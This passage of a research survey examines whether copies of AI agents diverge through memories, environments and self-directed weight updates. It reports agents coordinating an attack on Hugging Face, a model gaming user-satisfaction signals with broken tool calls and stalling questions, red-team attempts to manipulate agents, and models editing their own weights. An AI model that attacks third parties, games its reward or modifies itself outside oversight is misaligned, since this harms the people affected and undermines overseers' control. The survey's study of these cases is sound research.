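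Claude Opus 4 entered the spiritual state even in some automated tests where Anthropic gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. This happened within 50 turns in about 13 percent of the tests. One conversation began with plans for a criminal network and ended with references to Buddhist emptiness.

A rate of 13 percent could matter a great deal for agents that run for a long time without a reset. If the chance were the same in every block of 50 turns, an agent would have about a 75 percent chance (1 − 0.87¹⁰) of reaching the state within 500 turns. That assumption probably doesn't hold, because these tests were attempts to provoke unusual behavior, and an agent whose context keeps filling with new orders has less to build on. But the calculation shows why a test of 15 turns can't rule out the state in an agent that works for weeks.

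A closer comparison is *ContextEcho* (2026), which tests whether models still behave like their trained persona after a long programming session with tools. According to an ActuIA news article, the benchmark covers 23 models, and summarizing the session did not reliably correct drift from that persona. The researchers' remedy is a reminder of about 78 tokens that tells the model it is an AI assistant and shows an example of the required format.

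Some of the drift has little to do with persona. On four formats held back for testing, the persona reminder raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but a message with the same structure and no mention of the persona worked just as well. The models may have needed only a reminder of how to lay out an answer.

Copies can drift away from the default without becoming more alike. Two copies that spend a week on the same kind of program may pick up the same clipped style, while a third that writes to customers picks up a different one. An experimenter could test whether long sessions make copies more alike by taking copies from many different long sessions and giving them all the same unfamiliar request. Their answers would be more alike than those of copies with short histories if they had drifted into one attractor state, and less alike if each had adapted to its own work.

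Copies may also converge more in conversation than in anything else they do. In both *OpenLife* and Takata and colleagues' simulation, agents' messages were more alike than their other output. Two copies on the returns desk could write increasingly similar messages to each other and still make different decisions about the next damaged parcel.

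## Persistent agents observed outside controlled simulations

Agents in everyday use work with real tools and real people, and build up weeks of history. Some differences between copies may appear only under these conditions. A simulated agent that handles product returns rarely has a manager who rewrites its instructions, a machine that lacks the right software, or a customer who spends an hour trying to trick it.

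Observation lacks matched starting conditions and repeated runs. Suppose a shop finds after six months that one of its returns agents is stricter than another. The cause could be experience, a different manager, or something in the original setup, and the shop has no second copy of either agent to compare it with. Observation can still show that something is possible. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* calls the events in its long-running group of agents "existence proofs".

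### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands, and connected them to Discord. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and often tried to make them misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Shapira (2026), on the project's *Agents of Chaos* website, lists who ran on what:

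| Agent | Model | Owner | Case studies, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Kimi K2.5 | Chris | 8 |
| Flux | Kimi K2.5 | Chris | 1 |
| Jarvis | Kimi K2.5 | Danny (fictional) | 2 |
| Quinn | Kimi K2.5 | Avery | 1 |
| Doug | Claude Opus 4.6 | Andy | 5 |
| Mira | Claude Opus 4.6 | Andy | 4 |

There were thus four copies of one model and two of another, but they didn't necessarily start with the same instructions. When an OpenClaw agent first starts, its owner gives it a name and a personality, which the harness stores in files and adds to the context on every turn. The agent can rewrite any of these files, including its persona and operating instructions. Alisch and colleagues could transplant a memory store without changing the persona prompt, but an OpenClaw agent can write its experiences into its persona, which makes memory and persona harder to separate.

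#### Doug and Mira

Doug and Mira ran on the same model and had the same owner, so they come closest to a matched pair. Natalie Shapira asked each of them separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When Andy later reminded both agents to check their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug warned Mira that Shapira's request looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira replied that it had trusted the research context more, and said it would refuse such requests in future.

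This exchange is weak evidence of character, although it looks like a cautious agent correcting a trusting one. According to the logs, it took place on February 3, one day after the agents went live, so neither had much history. It was also a single decision, and if every copy refused such requests 20 percent of the time, two copies would disagree in 32 percent of cases by chance. Shapira's earlier emails with the two agents may also have differed.

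In other tests the two agents behaved much alike. Both carried out most of the commands Shapira gave them without Andy's permission. When she asked them to remember their conversations with her, each created a file about her and kept adding to it. Both also rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be the real Andy and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Despite their separate memories, both made the same mistake of checking this claim with Andy's Discord account, which the impostor supposedly controlled. Shapira and colleagues point out that the agents' agreement reinforced the mistake.

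Mira's new caution may not have lasted, because Shapira and colleagues could not find a persistent entry about the new policy in Mira's memory files. If no other stored text recorded the policy, a context reset would have made Mira as compliant as before.

Doug also had a skill that Mira lacked. With some human help, it had learned to download research papers, and a researcher prompted it to teach Mira. Doug's instructions failed at first because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked Mira's download attempt as automated traffic. Doug then suggested an alternative address, which worked. Doug's apparent skill therefore depended partly on its machine and partly on advice it could pass on in one conversation.

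#### What 707 edits can show

The Agents of Chaos dashboard *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) records 707 edits to text files by Ash, Doug and Mira, in 335 sessions over 22 days. About a tenth of the edits were to the agents' main long-term memory files. The agents also wrote daily logs, task lists and essays. Ash produced a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Doug and Mira together wrote a long essay about how autonomous agents think, and Doug proposed a system for messaging between bots that it called the Callosum.

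The agents' files differed, as would be expected of agents with different tasks and conversations. To show lasting divergence, an experimenter would have to load Doug's files into one fresh copy of their model and Mira's into another, then find that the copies handled unfamiliar requests differently. Counting edits can't show this. Ash ran on a different model, so it can't be compared with the other two as a copy. The project has published session logs, so researchers may be able to reconstruct enough of the files to run this test.

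According to the dashboard, the agents decided to write the essays without a prompt from any researcher. However, Shapira and colleagues report that people initiated most of the agents' actions and set most of their general direction, and that the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. Both accounts can be true if the agents chose their own topics within broader assignments. In that case, their preference for essays about agents may reflect what people had asked them to do, or a default tendency of the model.

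#### Characters that other people wrote

Several episodes would look like signs of individual character to someone who saw only the agent's side.

| What an observer would see | What else explains it |
|---|---|
| Ash starts calling itself Amber | A researcher posing as Chris had it overwrite its identity and memory files |
| Ash adopts a special speaking style with certain people | A researcher wrote the styles into an online document linked from Ash's memory |
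| Ash insists for over an hour that it will leave the server, then stays | One researcher pressed it to leave, and its owner then told it to stay |
| Quinn breaks off when politics comes up | The company that provides Kimi K2.5 cut off its replies |
| Flux believes it has a twin, while Ash recognizes the mistake | Flux misread its own messages in the channel as another agent's |

Researchers also tested Ash in far more ways than the other three Kimi agents, which may be why it seems the most complicated. Scheduled tasks often failed until the agents' harness, OpenClaw, was upgraded during the study, so an agent could have suddenly become more dependable without learning anything.

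### The AI Village

Agents in the AI Village have much longer histories. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, started the project in April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours a day. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it has grown to 27 agents that run for eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. The organizers give the agents goals, such as running a merchandise store, and set sixteen between April and December 2025.

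Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* describes the Village's first five months, when it hosted eleven models with one agent each. No two agents were copies of the same model, so there was no way to observe whether copies would pursue different goals or form different habits. The agents seemed very different from one another. The agent running on OpenAI's o3 maintained spreadsheets for weeks and invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slow but always stayed on task.

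Some of these personalities reappeared in related models. Claude Opus 4.1 joined later than Opus 4 but seemed similar, and GPT-5 began its first goal by creating a spreadsheet. This suggests that training accounts for much of what observers noticed, though observers who expect OpenAI's models to make spreadsheets are also more likely to remember when one does. An agent's model can also affect which other agents it talks to. According to the AI Village blog, the organizers usually put the leading companies' most capable models in one chat room and all the others in another.

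#### One agent's change of character

The best evidence about memory comes from comparing one agent with its earlier self. The agent running on Google's Gemini came to believe that bugs were sabotaging its work, and published a plea for help. The organizers encouraged it and explained that the problem was mostly its own failure to click buttons. Later it became unusually persistent, although it still blamed the software.

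Tekofsky attributes much of this to the agent's notes. The agents write their own memories and summarize them when the notes grow too long. An agent that has recorded 37 software errors will expect the next misclick to be another one, and a human correction adds only one note to the contrary. The returns agent that distrusted photographs showed the same kind of path dependence. In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, she says that choosing what to remember lets an agent develop its own persona.

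Other explanations fit the change too:

- The breakdown came after the organizers closed the chat to human visitors, so the agent had lost a source of correction.
- The organizers' encouragement may have changed its behavior directly, while the conversation was still in its context.
- Other agents endorsed its mistakes, and eventually the whole Village believed that its computers were faulty.
- Any Gemini copy might respond to a difficult interface with despair.

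A second Gemini agent with an empty memory and the same tasks would have helped test the last possibility. Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of AI Digest, told the magazine Shaastra that the memory documents give some idea of the agents' personalities because each agent likes to track different things. But when every agent runs on a different model, what each one tracks could come from its weights as much as from its experience.

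### Variety and sameness on Moltbook

Moltbook has far more agents, but observers know much less about each one. It opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, collected 44,411 posts and 12,209 communities from before February 1. That averages fewer than four posts per community, so the number of communities may overstate the variety.

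The number of agents is similarly misleading. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows a version of the site's homepage that lists more than 2.8 million agents and 1.5 million posts. Even if no agent had posted twice, well over a million agents had no posts on the site.

#### Roles after twelve days

Agents quickly came to occupy different positions. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) analyzed 15,083 accounts over the first twelve days. They found that attention was extremely concentrated and mostly one-way, and that accounts had separated into hierarchical roles. Each account had written an average of 1.3 posts and 12.8 comments, which is very little to infer a habit from.

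A role of this kind may depend more on an agent's audience than on the agent itself. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10 percent of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes. If upvotes make a post more visible, one lucky early post could make its author prominent even if thousands of other agents would have written much the same thing. To find out whether prominent agents differ from the rest, a researcher would have to hide their names and vote counts and see whether their new posts still attract attention.

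#### Communities with their own norms

Other results suggest that agents can become more alike. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. This fits the naming game, in which agents within a group settled on the same name, though separate groups could settle on different ones. Two copies could therefore differ because they post in different communities, and become alike again if one moved.

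But agents may also join communities whose style already suits them. Records of the same agents over a month can help separate these explanations, because they show whether an agent's style changed after it arrived. They can't rule out that the agent's owner edited its instructions during that month.

#### Why the owner's persona gets in the way

The persona an owner writes for an agent affects the agent's experiences as well as its style. An agent whose owner describes it as a philosopher will probably join a philosophy community, read philosophical posts and earn upvotes for philosophical replies. After a month, its memory will match its persona. If no other agent has the same persona, researchers can't statistically separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the month's experiences.

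A clean comparison would need many agents with the same model and persona, assigned at random to different communities. Ordinary Moltbook data doesn't provide this, although researchers have varied persona and model in a controlled study based on the site. Several other things could also make a Moltbook account seem to have a character of its own:

- Owners choose the model and the harness, so two accounts may not be copies at all.
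- Many agents work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding agents, and their memories may be full of their owners' concerns.
- An owner can ask for a particular post. Ash once published a long account of how it had protected a secret, after Chris asked it to summarize the previous day and post about it.
- The author may be a person. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that some people appear to have been posing as agents.

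*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), by contrast, describes interactions on Moltbook as having no human participants. If Huamani's report is right, some of the site's most distinctive voices could be human. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) questions whether the posting is social activity or only resembles it. If agents mostly ignore one another's posts, they have little chance to influence one another.

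### Who took part in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test began exchanging messages. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in contact went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They estimate that about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a single unreleased model.

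Timing, rather than a difference in willingness to attack, probably explains most of the split between the 700 agents that joined the attack and the 500 that did not. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined, so at most 53 stayed out. Most of the 500 nonparticipants therefore came from outside this group, and many of those had probably stopped running or were doing little by then.

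Even the agents that were present but stayed out may not have differed in character from those that joined. If every copy had a 95 percent chance of joining, about 27 of the 533 would have stayed out by chance. At least one agent did decide not to participate, because it judged another agent's activity to be malicious. Running many copies from just before that decision would show whether the agent's history made refusal likely or refusal was a rare choice that any copy might have made.

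Some of the agents that joined coordinated the work, and others specialized in parts of it that they called "lanes". Two agents had exactly the same task. One had started the main message board, and the other arrived about ten hours later with a much larger budget for further work. The earlier agent handed over its notes, explaining in its reasoning that the newcomer had the resources to take over. The newcomer then organized hundreds of agents and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

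Budgets shaped other roles too. Long-running agents recruited agents near their budget limits to take part in experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. Another agent became an important coordinator soon after making a technical breakthrough. Chance and circumstances could have produced all these roles, and the messages agents then addressed to one another would have helped maintain them.

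Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on another AI model to read the transcripts and identify the main coordinators, and they warn that it made mistakes. The record also covers only a few days, and many agents, including all the coordinators the model identified, had stopped by early July 12. Nobody moved a coordinator to a new group to see whether it would take charge again. A fresh copy with the same budget, arrival time and messages might well have taken the same role.

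## Agents that change their own weights

So far, the differences between copies have been in stored text, saved code or the agents' surroundings. Now suppose the returns desk trains each copy every night on the cases it handled that day. The copies start with the same weights, but their weights differ after the first night.

A note affects a copy only when the harness puts it in the context, but a change to the weights can affect every token the copy writes. If training has made one copy distrust photographs of damage, that copy distrusts them without having to look up a note. It may also become more guarded about travel and contracts, because the same weights produce those answers. Erasing all their text would make copies with frozen weights alike again, but it would not undo a change to the weights. A manager can read a note about photographs and delete it, but a weight update consists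 of millions of numbers, and researchers usually have to test the model to find out what the update does.

The same information can have different effects in an agent's prompt and in its weights. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) describes an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B that succeeded 51.4 percent of the time without help. Adding a summary to its prompt lowered this to 49.3 percent, while using the same summary to update its weights raised it to 54.3 percent. According to the paper, adding the summary to the prompt hurt performance because the extra text competed for attention with the growing record of the task.

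### How experience becomes a weight update

An update cycle usually has five steps:

1. The system selects experience. *CLaaS* (2026), for example, stores an agent's recent runs in a buffer so that training can use each run more than once.
2. It turns the runs into training examples. It may simply keep the successful replies, or have a model write new text about what happened. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task several times, and the system compares each score with the average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
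3. It adjusts the weights to make the better replies more likely. It can change all of them or train only a small adapter.
4. It tests the updated model on cases that were not in the training data.
5. It keeps the update or goes back to the previous weights.

The most common adapter is LoRA. It leaves the original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W₀ + (α/r)BA, where r is the adapter's rank and α sets its strength. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter for it contains 262,144, or 1.6 percent as many. An engineer can remove the whole adapter, but can't easily remove only what it learned about photographs.

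Adapters can also accumulate. *SPACE-LoRA* (2026) describes a setup that trains a new adapter for each task and freezes the older ones. The model uses the sum of all of them, so a new adapter can still disturb an old skill.

With GRPO, chance can affect what an agent learns next. An agent learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same score, because each score then equals the average. A copy that occasionally succeeded with courier complaints after its early training could therefore keep improving at them, while a copy that always failed would not.

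### A model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model take over the second step of the cycle and sometimes part of the third. Their system, SEAL, gives the model new information and has it write a "self-edit" containing training data or settings for its own update. The system then applies the edit and tests the result.

SEAL also trains the model to write better edits. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B read a short passage and listed its implications. The researchers trained an adapter on the list, then asked questions about the passage without showing it. They tried five lists for each of 50 passages and trained the model to write lists like the best of each five. After two rounds, they tested the model on new passages. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly without seeing the passage.

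| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage itself barely helped, so most of the improvement came from how the model rewrote it. Rewriting could also make copies diverge, because two copies that read the same passage would write different lists by chance, and training would then carry those differences into their weights. Zweiger and colleagues don't compare models trained on different lists, so the size of this effect is unknown.

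In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B generated configurations for its own training on puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning with colored grids. Each configuration specified whether to rotate or flip the examples and how fast and how long to train. After practice on 11 puzzles, the model generated five configurations for each of eight others, and 72.5 percent of them led to a correct answer. Without the practice, 20 percent did, and the model solved none of the puzzles when it only read the examples instead of training on them. The test covered only 40 configurations, and the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, since a configuration designed by people solved all eight.

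The method requires a lot of computation. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because the system had to train and evaluate a whole model. One round of the passage experiment required 750 of these tests and took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. SEAL also needs questions with known answers to tell good edits from bad ones. A returns agent has no known answer for whether a customer it refused was honest.

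Most of these tests measured one update, or one batch of passages, at a time. When the researchers updated a model on a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. This is catastrophic forgetting: new training overwrites the effects of old training. The model did not collapse, though the researchers had not built in any protection against forgetting.

SEAL gives a model only partial control over its own learning. The model writes training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. A later study, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), has the same limit, though it points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system.

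### Agents that learn during use

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested learning on the job more directly. Agents running on Qwen3.5-9B worked through 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one code library, managing files, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting database queries. Each agent made 16 attempts at each task. The researchers scored these attempts before the agent learned from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. They ran each setting with five random task orders.

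| What carried experience forward | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8 |
| Weights, updated by GRPO | 37.0 |
| Weights, updated by self-distillation | 27.1 |
| Records of past attempts in the context | 49.4 |
| Records in the context, and GRPO | 51.6 |

The last two rows show the best policy for choosing which records to keep. Past records helped more than either kind of weight update, although GRPO did about as well in the database setting, which had the most tasks.

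Self-distillation trains a model to imitate the predictions it makes when it can also see a successful attempt or feedback. In the file-management setting, this lowered the success rate from 57.7 to 44.8 percent. The experiment had no step for rejecting bad updates, so each agent continued from its updated weights even when an update had made it worse.

GRPO and the context seemed to affect the agents differently. Agents with past records in their context spent less time looking up how the files and apps worked, but they also skipped useful checks. In the database setting, they increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking but not the unnecessary lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that this kind of training can refine how an agent uses its past experience.

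A tendency to check one's work resembles a lasting habit more than a fact about a database does. But each agent was tested in the setting where it had learned, so the result doesn't show whether an adapter trained on database queries would make an agent more careful with returned goods.

#### Editing the numbers directly

A model may also be able to change its weights without ordinary training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers on mathematics problems. The model could edit the weights with code and run itself to test the result. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems by 6.6 percentage points.

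That was the best of the eight sessions of the main procedure reported in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Three sessions ended in submitted edits and five in withdrawals. The other two edits gained 4.0 and 0.5 points, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Three smaller models in the same family either made no edit or damaged themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication.

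Every session also started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The experiment shows that separate sessions can give copies of one model different weights, but it does not show that a copy can keep developing in its own direction over many edits.

### One shared update or many separate ones

Training on experience makes agents differ only if they receive different updates. If the returns desk combines all its cases, trains one new version and gives it to every copy, the copies all change in the same way. One copy's encounter with a dishonest customer may affect all the others, but training on it doesn't make that copy different from them.

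In the clearest deployed example, Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant, trains its Composer model on signals from real users' interactions and can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor described this process in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Two programmers may have very different interactions with Composer, but both feed the same training process.

A summary by daily.dev reports that one version's edits remained in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. The model also learned to avoid bad scores by making broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. A shared update can spread bad habits like these to every copy at once, but if copies are updated separately, the habits might affect only some of them and look like individual character.

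Datawizz (2026) advertises a system that lets companies retrain specialized models on their own usage data, including corrections to customer-support replies. Two companies that started with the same model could end up with different models, while the agents within each company stayed alike. The announcement is marketing and gives no measurements of such differences.

SEAL and the systems in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments are research prototypes. Most chat models don't update their weights from individual conversations. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust a model's weights in large batches before release, and that praising a reply during a chat does not change them.

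Companies have reasons to avoid separate updates even when they are technically possible. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI systems at the company, says that users trust a model partly because its weights stay the same. He warns that a model that kept learning "could behave differently for different users". At a returns desk, for example, two customers with the same broken lamp could get different answers.

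### Eleven models trained on different text

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, tested whether different training can give one model different personalities. They trained eleven variants of Llama-3-8B, each on a different collection of text containing 68.6 million tokens. The "Legal Analyst" was trained on court documents, for example, and the "Technical Communicator" on programming forums and code. Each variant then answered a personality questionnaire of about a thousand items that scores five traits from 1 to 5.

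The variants' average scores ranged from 2.75 to 3.46. They differed most in conscientiousness, where the Health Advisor scored 3.46 and the Cultural Scholar 2.93. Wang and colleagues conclude that experience gives language models stable personality profiles.

The scores are close to what random answers would produce. If a model chose uniformly at random among the five options, its answers would average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The original model's averages ranged from 3.07 to 3.33, and its standard deviations from 1.32 to 1.44. With about 200 items per trait and a typical standard deviation of 1.3, chance alone would give the variants' averages a standard deviation of about 0.09 (1.3 / √200).

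| Trait | Original model | Average of the variants | Standard deviation across variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 3.01 | 0.15 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 3.14 | 0.15 |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 3.03 | 0.10 |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 3.02 | 0.09 |
| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.92 | 0.12 |

On this estimate, the variants probably differed in openness and conscientiousness, but their differences in extraversion and agreeableness could easily be due to chance. The calculation assumes independent answers, so it would overstate the role of chance if the models answered the same items consistently. All eleven variants also scored below the original in extraversion, so further training seems to have moved them in the same direction more than it separated them.

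#### Experience without expertise

The training mostly lowered the variants' scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. In 154 subject-by-subject comparisons with the original model, the variants scored higher in only five. The Legal Analyst's score on law fell from 73.9 to 70.2 percent on MMLU and from 21.9 to 20.4 percent on MMLU-Pro. The Patent Strategist, another variant with legal training, also scored below the original on both tests, although Wang and colleagues write that it improved in legal reasoning.

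They also report that more extraverted models did better on some of the harder subjects, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.48. With about a dozen models, a correlation has to be near 0.6 to be significant at the usual level. The original model had the highest extraversion score and most of the highest test scores, so it could account for much of the pattern if the analysis included it.

The researchers chose the text for each variant, with suggestions from GPT-5, so the experiment only partly models an agent that learns from its own work. The returns agent's choices affect what it experiences next, and much of its training text would be its own writing. It would also learn more slowly. If it handled 100 cases a day at 2,000 tokens each, it would need almost a year to collect as much text as each variant read.

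Wang and colleagues also trained only one variant on each collection, which makes it harder to separate the effects of experience from chance. Training several variants on the same court documents in different orders would show how much models can differ after the same experience.

### Testing trained copies with empty memories

To find out whether experience has changed the copies themselves, researchers would let identical agents train on their separate histories, erase all the agents' stored text, and then test them on unfamiliar tasks. A search found no such experiment, but two studies come close.

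In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of one model, each on its own answers. The copies solved the same 500 problems and debated their solutions, and the majority's final answer counted as correct. Some copies learned to write first answers by training on their own first answers that matched the majority's. Others learned to act as critics by training on debates in which they ended with the majority's answer. The training therefore rewarded agreement on the result but allowed different ways of reaching it.

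The method worked better than training a single model. Over five rounds on competition mathematics, the accuracy of a group of Phi-3 copies rose from 58.8 to 66.0 percent. When the agents shared one trained model instead, accuracy stopped improving after the first round and then fell, and their answers became more alike.

Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that separate training makes copies specialize. Their main evidence is that each critic found the other critics' answers more and more surprising on new problems. If p is the distribution of one copy's answers and q is another copy's, this average surprise is

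H(p) + D(p‖q)

where H(p) is the randomness in the first copy's own answers and D(p‖q) measures the difference between the two copies. The total could rise because each copy became less predictable, even if the copies did not move apart. Subtracting the first copy's surprise at its own answers would isolate the difference. A second measure, based on the meaning of the answers, showed that the group kept its variety but not that the variety clearly grew.

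The agents had no stored memories during these tests, but the critics could read summaries of the current debate. All the copies had also trained on the same problems. Any differences between critics therefore came from chance in their answers and from the debates, not from separate work histories.

#### Five orders of the same tasks

Mirtaheri and colleagues' weights-only agents started every task with an empty context. In each setting, five agents with the same original weights worked through the same tasks in different orders, so each built up its own adapter. Based on the published standard errors, the standard deviation of success rates across the five runs, averaged over the four settings, was about 1.8 points without learning, 3.0 with GRPO, and 4.7 with the best policy for keeping past records in the context.

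Learning therefore seems to have made the runs less alike, with records in the context having a larger effect than changes to the weights. That fits the policy, which kept the earliest successes until the space was full and then added nothing. But the order of tasks can also affect the scores directly, because a hard task is easier if it comes after the agent has learned something useful. These figures also can't show whether two adapters led to different habits.

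To test this properly, an experimenter could give each of those five adapters the same unfamiliar requests many times and compare the variation between adapters with the variation within each. A second group of adapters, each trained separately on the same history, would show how much of the difference comes from randomness in training. If the adapters with different histories differed more than this second group, experience would have changed the agents in a way that resetting their memories could not undo.

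### What would keep the copies together

Repeated updates can move two copies' weights further and further apart. Suppose each night's training shifts one copy's weights by one unit relative to the other's. If the direction is random each night, the expected distance after 100 nights is about 10 units, because random steps partly cancel. If one copy always handles couriers and the other always handles damage, the steps may point in the same direction and take the copies up to 100 units apart. A larger distance between weights doesn't always mean a larger difference in behavior, but this suggests that a steady difference in work would matter more than a few early accidents.

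Forgetting further weakens the effect of those accidents. If each nightly update preserves 95 percent of the effect of earlier ones, about 8 percent of the first night's effect remains after 50 more nights. The latest training would then have the most influence, whereas the earliest notes had the most in the urn model of the returns desk. But forgetting could also make the copies differ, if one lost its skill with contracts and the other lost its skill with travel.

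Testing before release can stop harmful changes without stopping divergence. A shop might reject any update that lowers the share of cases resolved correctly. Two copies could both pass while one became curt and the other chatty, because the test doesn't measure tone. Restoring the original weights is more thorough, since it removes everything a copy has learned by changing them. Fan and his co-authors restart every session from the original weights and want a person to approve each model that has changed itself.

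A company could also merge the copies by averaging their updates and giving the result to all of them. The copies would then be identical again, though the average might perform worse than the best of them. Merging every week would limit their differences to what they could learn in a week.

Adapters make it much cheaper to keep many versions of a model. A model with 9 billion weights takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a hundred fully retrained copies would need 1.8 terabytes. If each copy instead has an adapter 1.6 percent as large as the model, a hundred adapters add only about 29 gigabytes. The company would still have to test and monitor each version and investigate each copy's problems separately.

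Agents may not need to change their weights to learn. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes how people who are optimistic about current methods argue this. New employees often need six months to become useful, but a model with a large enough context might be able to read all six months of its work each time it runs. The differences between two returns agents would then stay in their records, where a manager could still exchange or delete them.

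## Copies with different memories compared with different models

A company that wants variety among the agents on its returns desk can run some of them on a different model instead of waiting for copies to become different. An experimenter has to vary both experience and model to find out whether a month of separate experience makes two agents as different as a change of model would.

### Crossing models with memories

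Suppose two copies of model A have worked for a month, one mostly with dishonest customers and the other mostly with honest ones. If we compared either copy with a new agent on model B, we couldn't tell whether a difference came from the model or from the new agent's empty memory. A fair comparison requires loading each memory into each model and running all four combinations many times on the same new claims. The numbers below are invented and show the average percentage of claims that each combination approves.

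| | Memory of dishonest customers | Memory of honest customers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 66 | 74 | 70 |
| Average | 58 | 72 | 65 |

Changing the model shifts approvals by 10 points on average, and changing the memory shifts them by 14. But changing the memory shifts approvals by 20 points for model A and only 8 for model B, a 12-point difference that statisticians call an interaction. Testing the memories on only one of the models would therefore give a misleading figure for their effect.

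Chance also makes single runs vary. If runs of the same combination of model and memory have a standard deviation of 6 points, the variance between single runs is 119. The model contributes (10/2)², or 25, memory (14/2)², or 49, their interaction (12/4)², or 9, and chance 6², or 36. Memory therefore accounts for 41 percent of the variance, chance for 30 percent, the model for 21 percent and the interaction for 8 percent.

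Repeated runs make it possible to separate the effects of model, memory, their interaction and chance. With ten runs of each combination of model and memory, the standard error is 1.9 points for the model effect and for the memory effect, and 3.8 points for the 12-point interaction. With one run of each, the standard errors rise to 6 and 12 points, and the experimenter cannot estimate how much chance contributes.

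The shares depend on which memories and models the experimenter picks. Using two extreme memories would exaggerate the effect of memory, and using two versions of one company's model would understate the effect of the choice of model. To represent an ordinary returns desk, the experimenter would need several memories that copies wrote during normal work and several models that the shop might use. Alisch and colleagues swapped memories between agents on one model, and Choi and colleagues passed histories from one model to another, but neither group tested every combination of memory and model.

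### The same memory on three models

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, come closer to making this comparison. They tested whether agents running on three models would follow rules under pressure, using 96 scenarios from 12 regulated fields. Each agent first described how it would handle a conflict between a rule and outside pressure. It then chose among several actions in a scenario and responded to someone who challenged its choice. Another model judged whether the agent's final choice complied with the rules.

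Every model faced each scenario five times in each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs:

- The agent had a persona prompt and a memory.
- The agent had the same persona prompt and memory, reloaded in a fresh session.
- The agent had neither.
- The agent had both, plus a note explaining that its underlying system had changed but its identity had not.

The persona was an assistant for whom rules are not negotiable. The memory consisted of three short entries about resisting pressure, such as refusing a manager's request to skip a verification step. The table shows the percentage of final choices that complied. The second column is calculated from the published effects.

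| Model | Neither | Persona and memory | Effect (95% interval) | Change after reload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0 | 93.8 | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) | −0.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.2 | 97.1 | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3 | 94.5 | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) | +0.2 |

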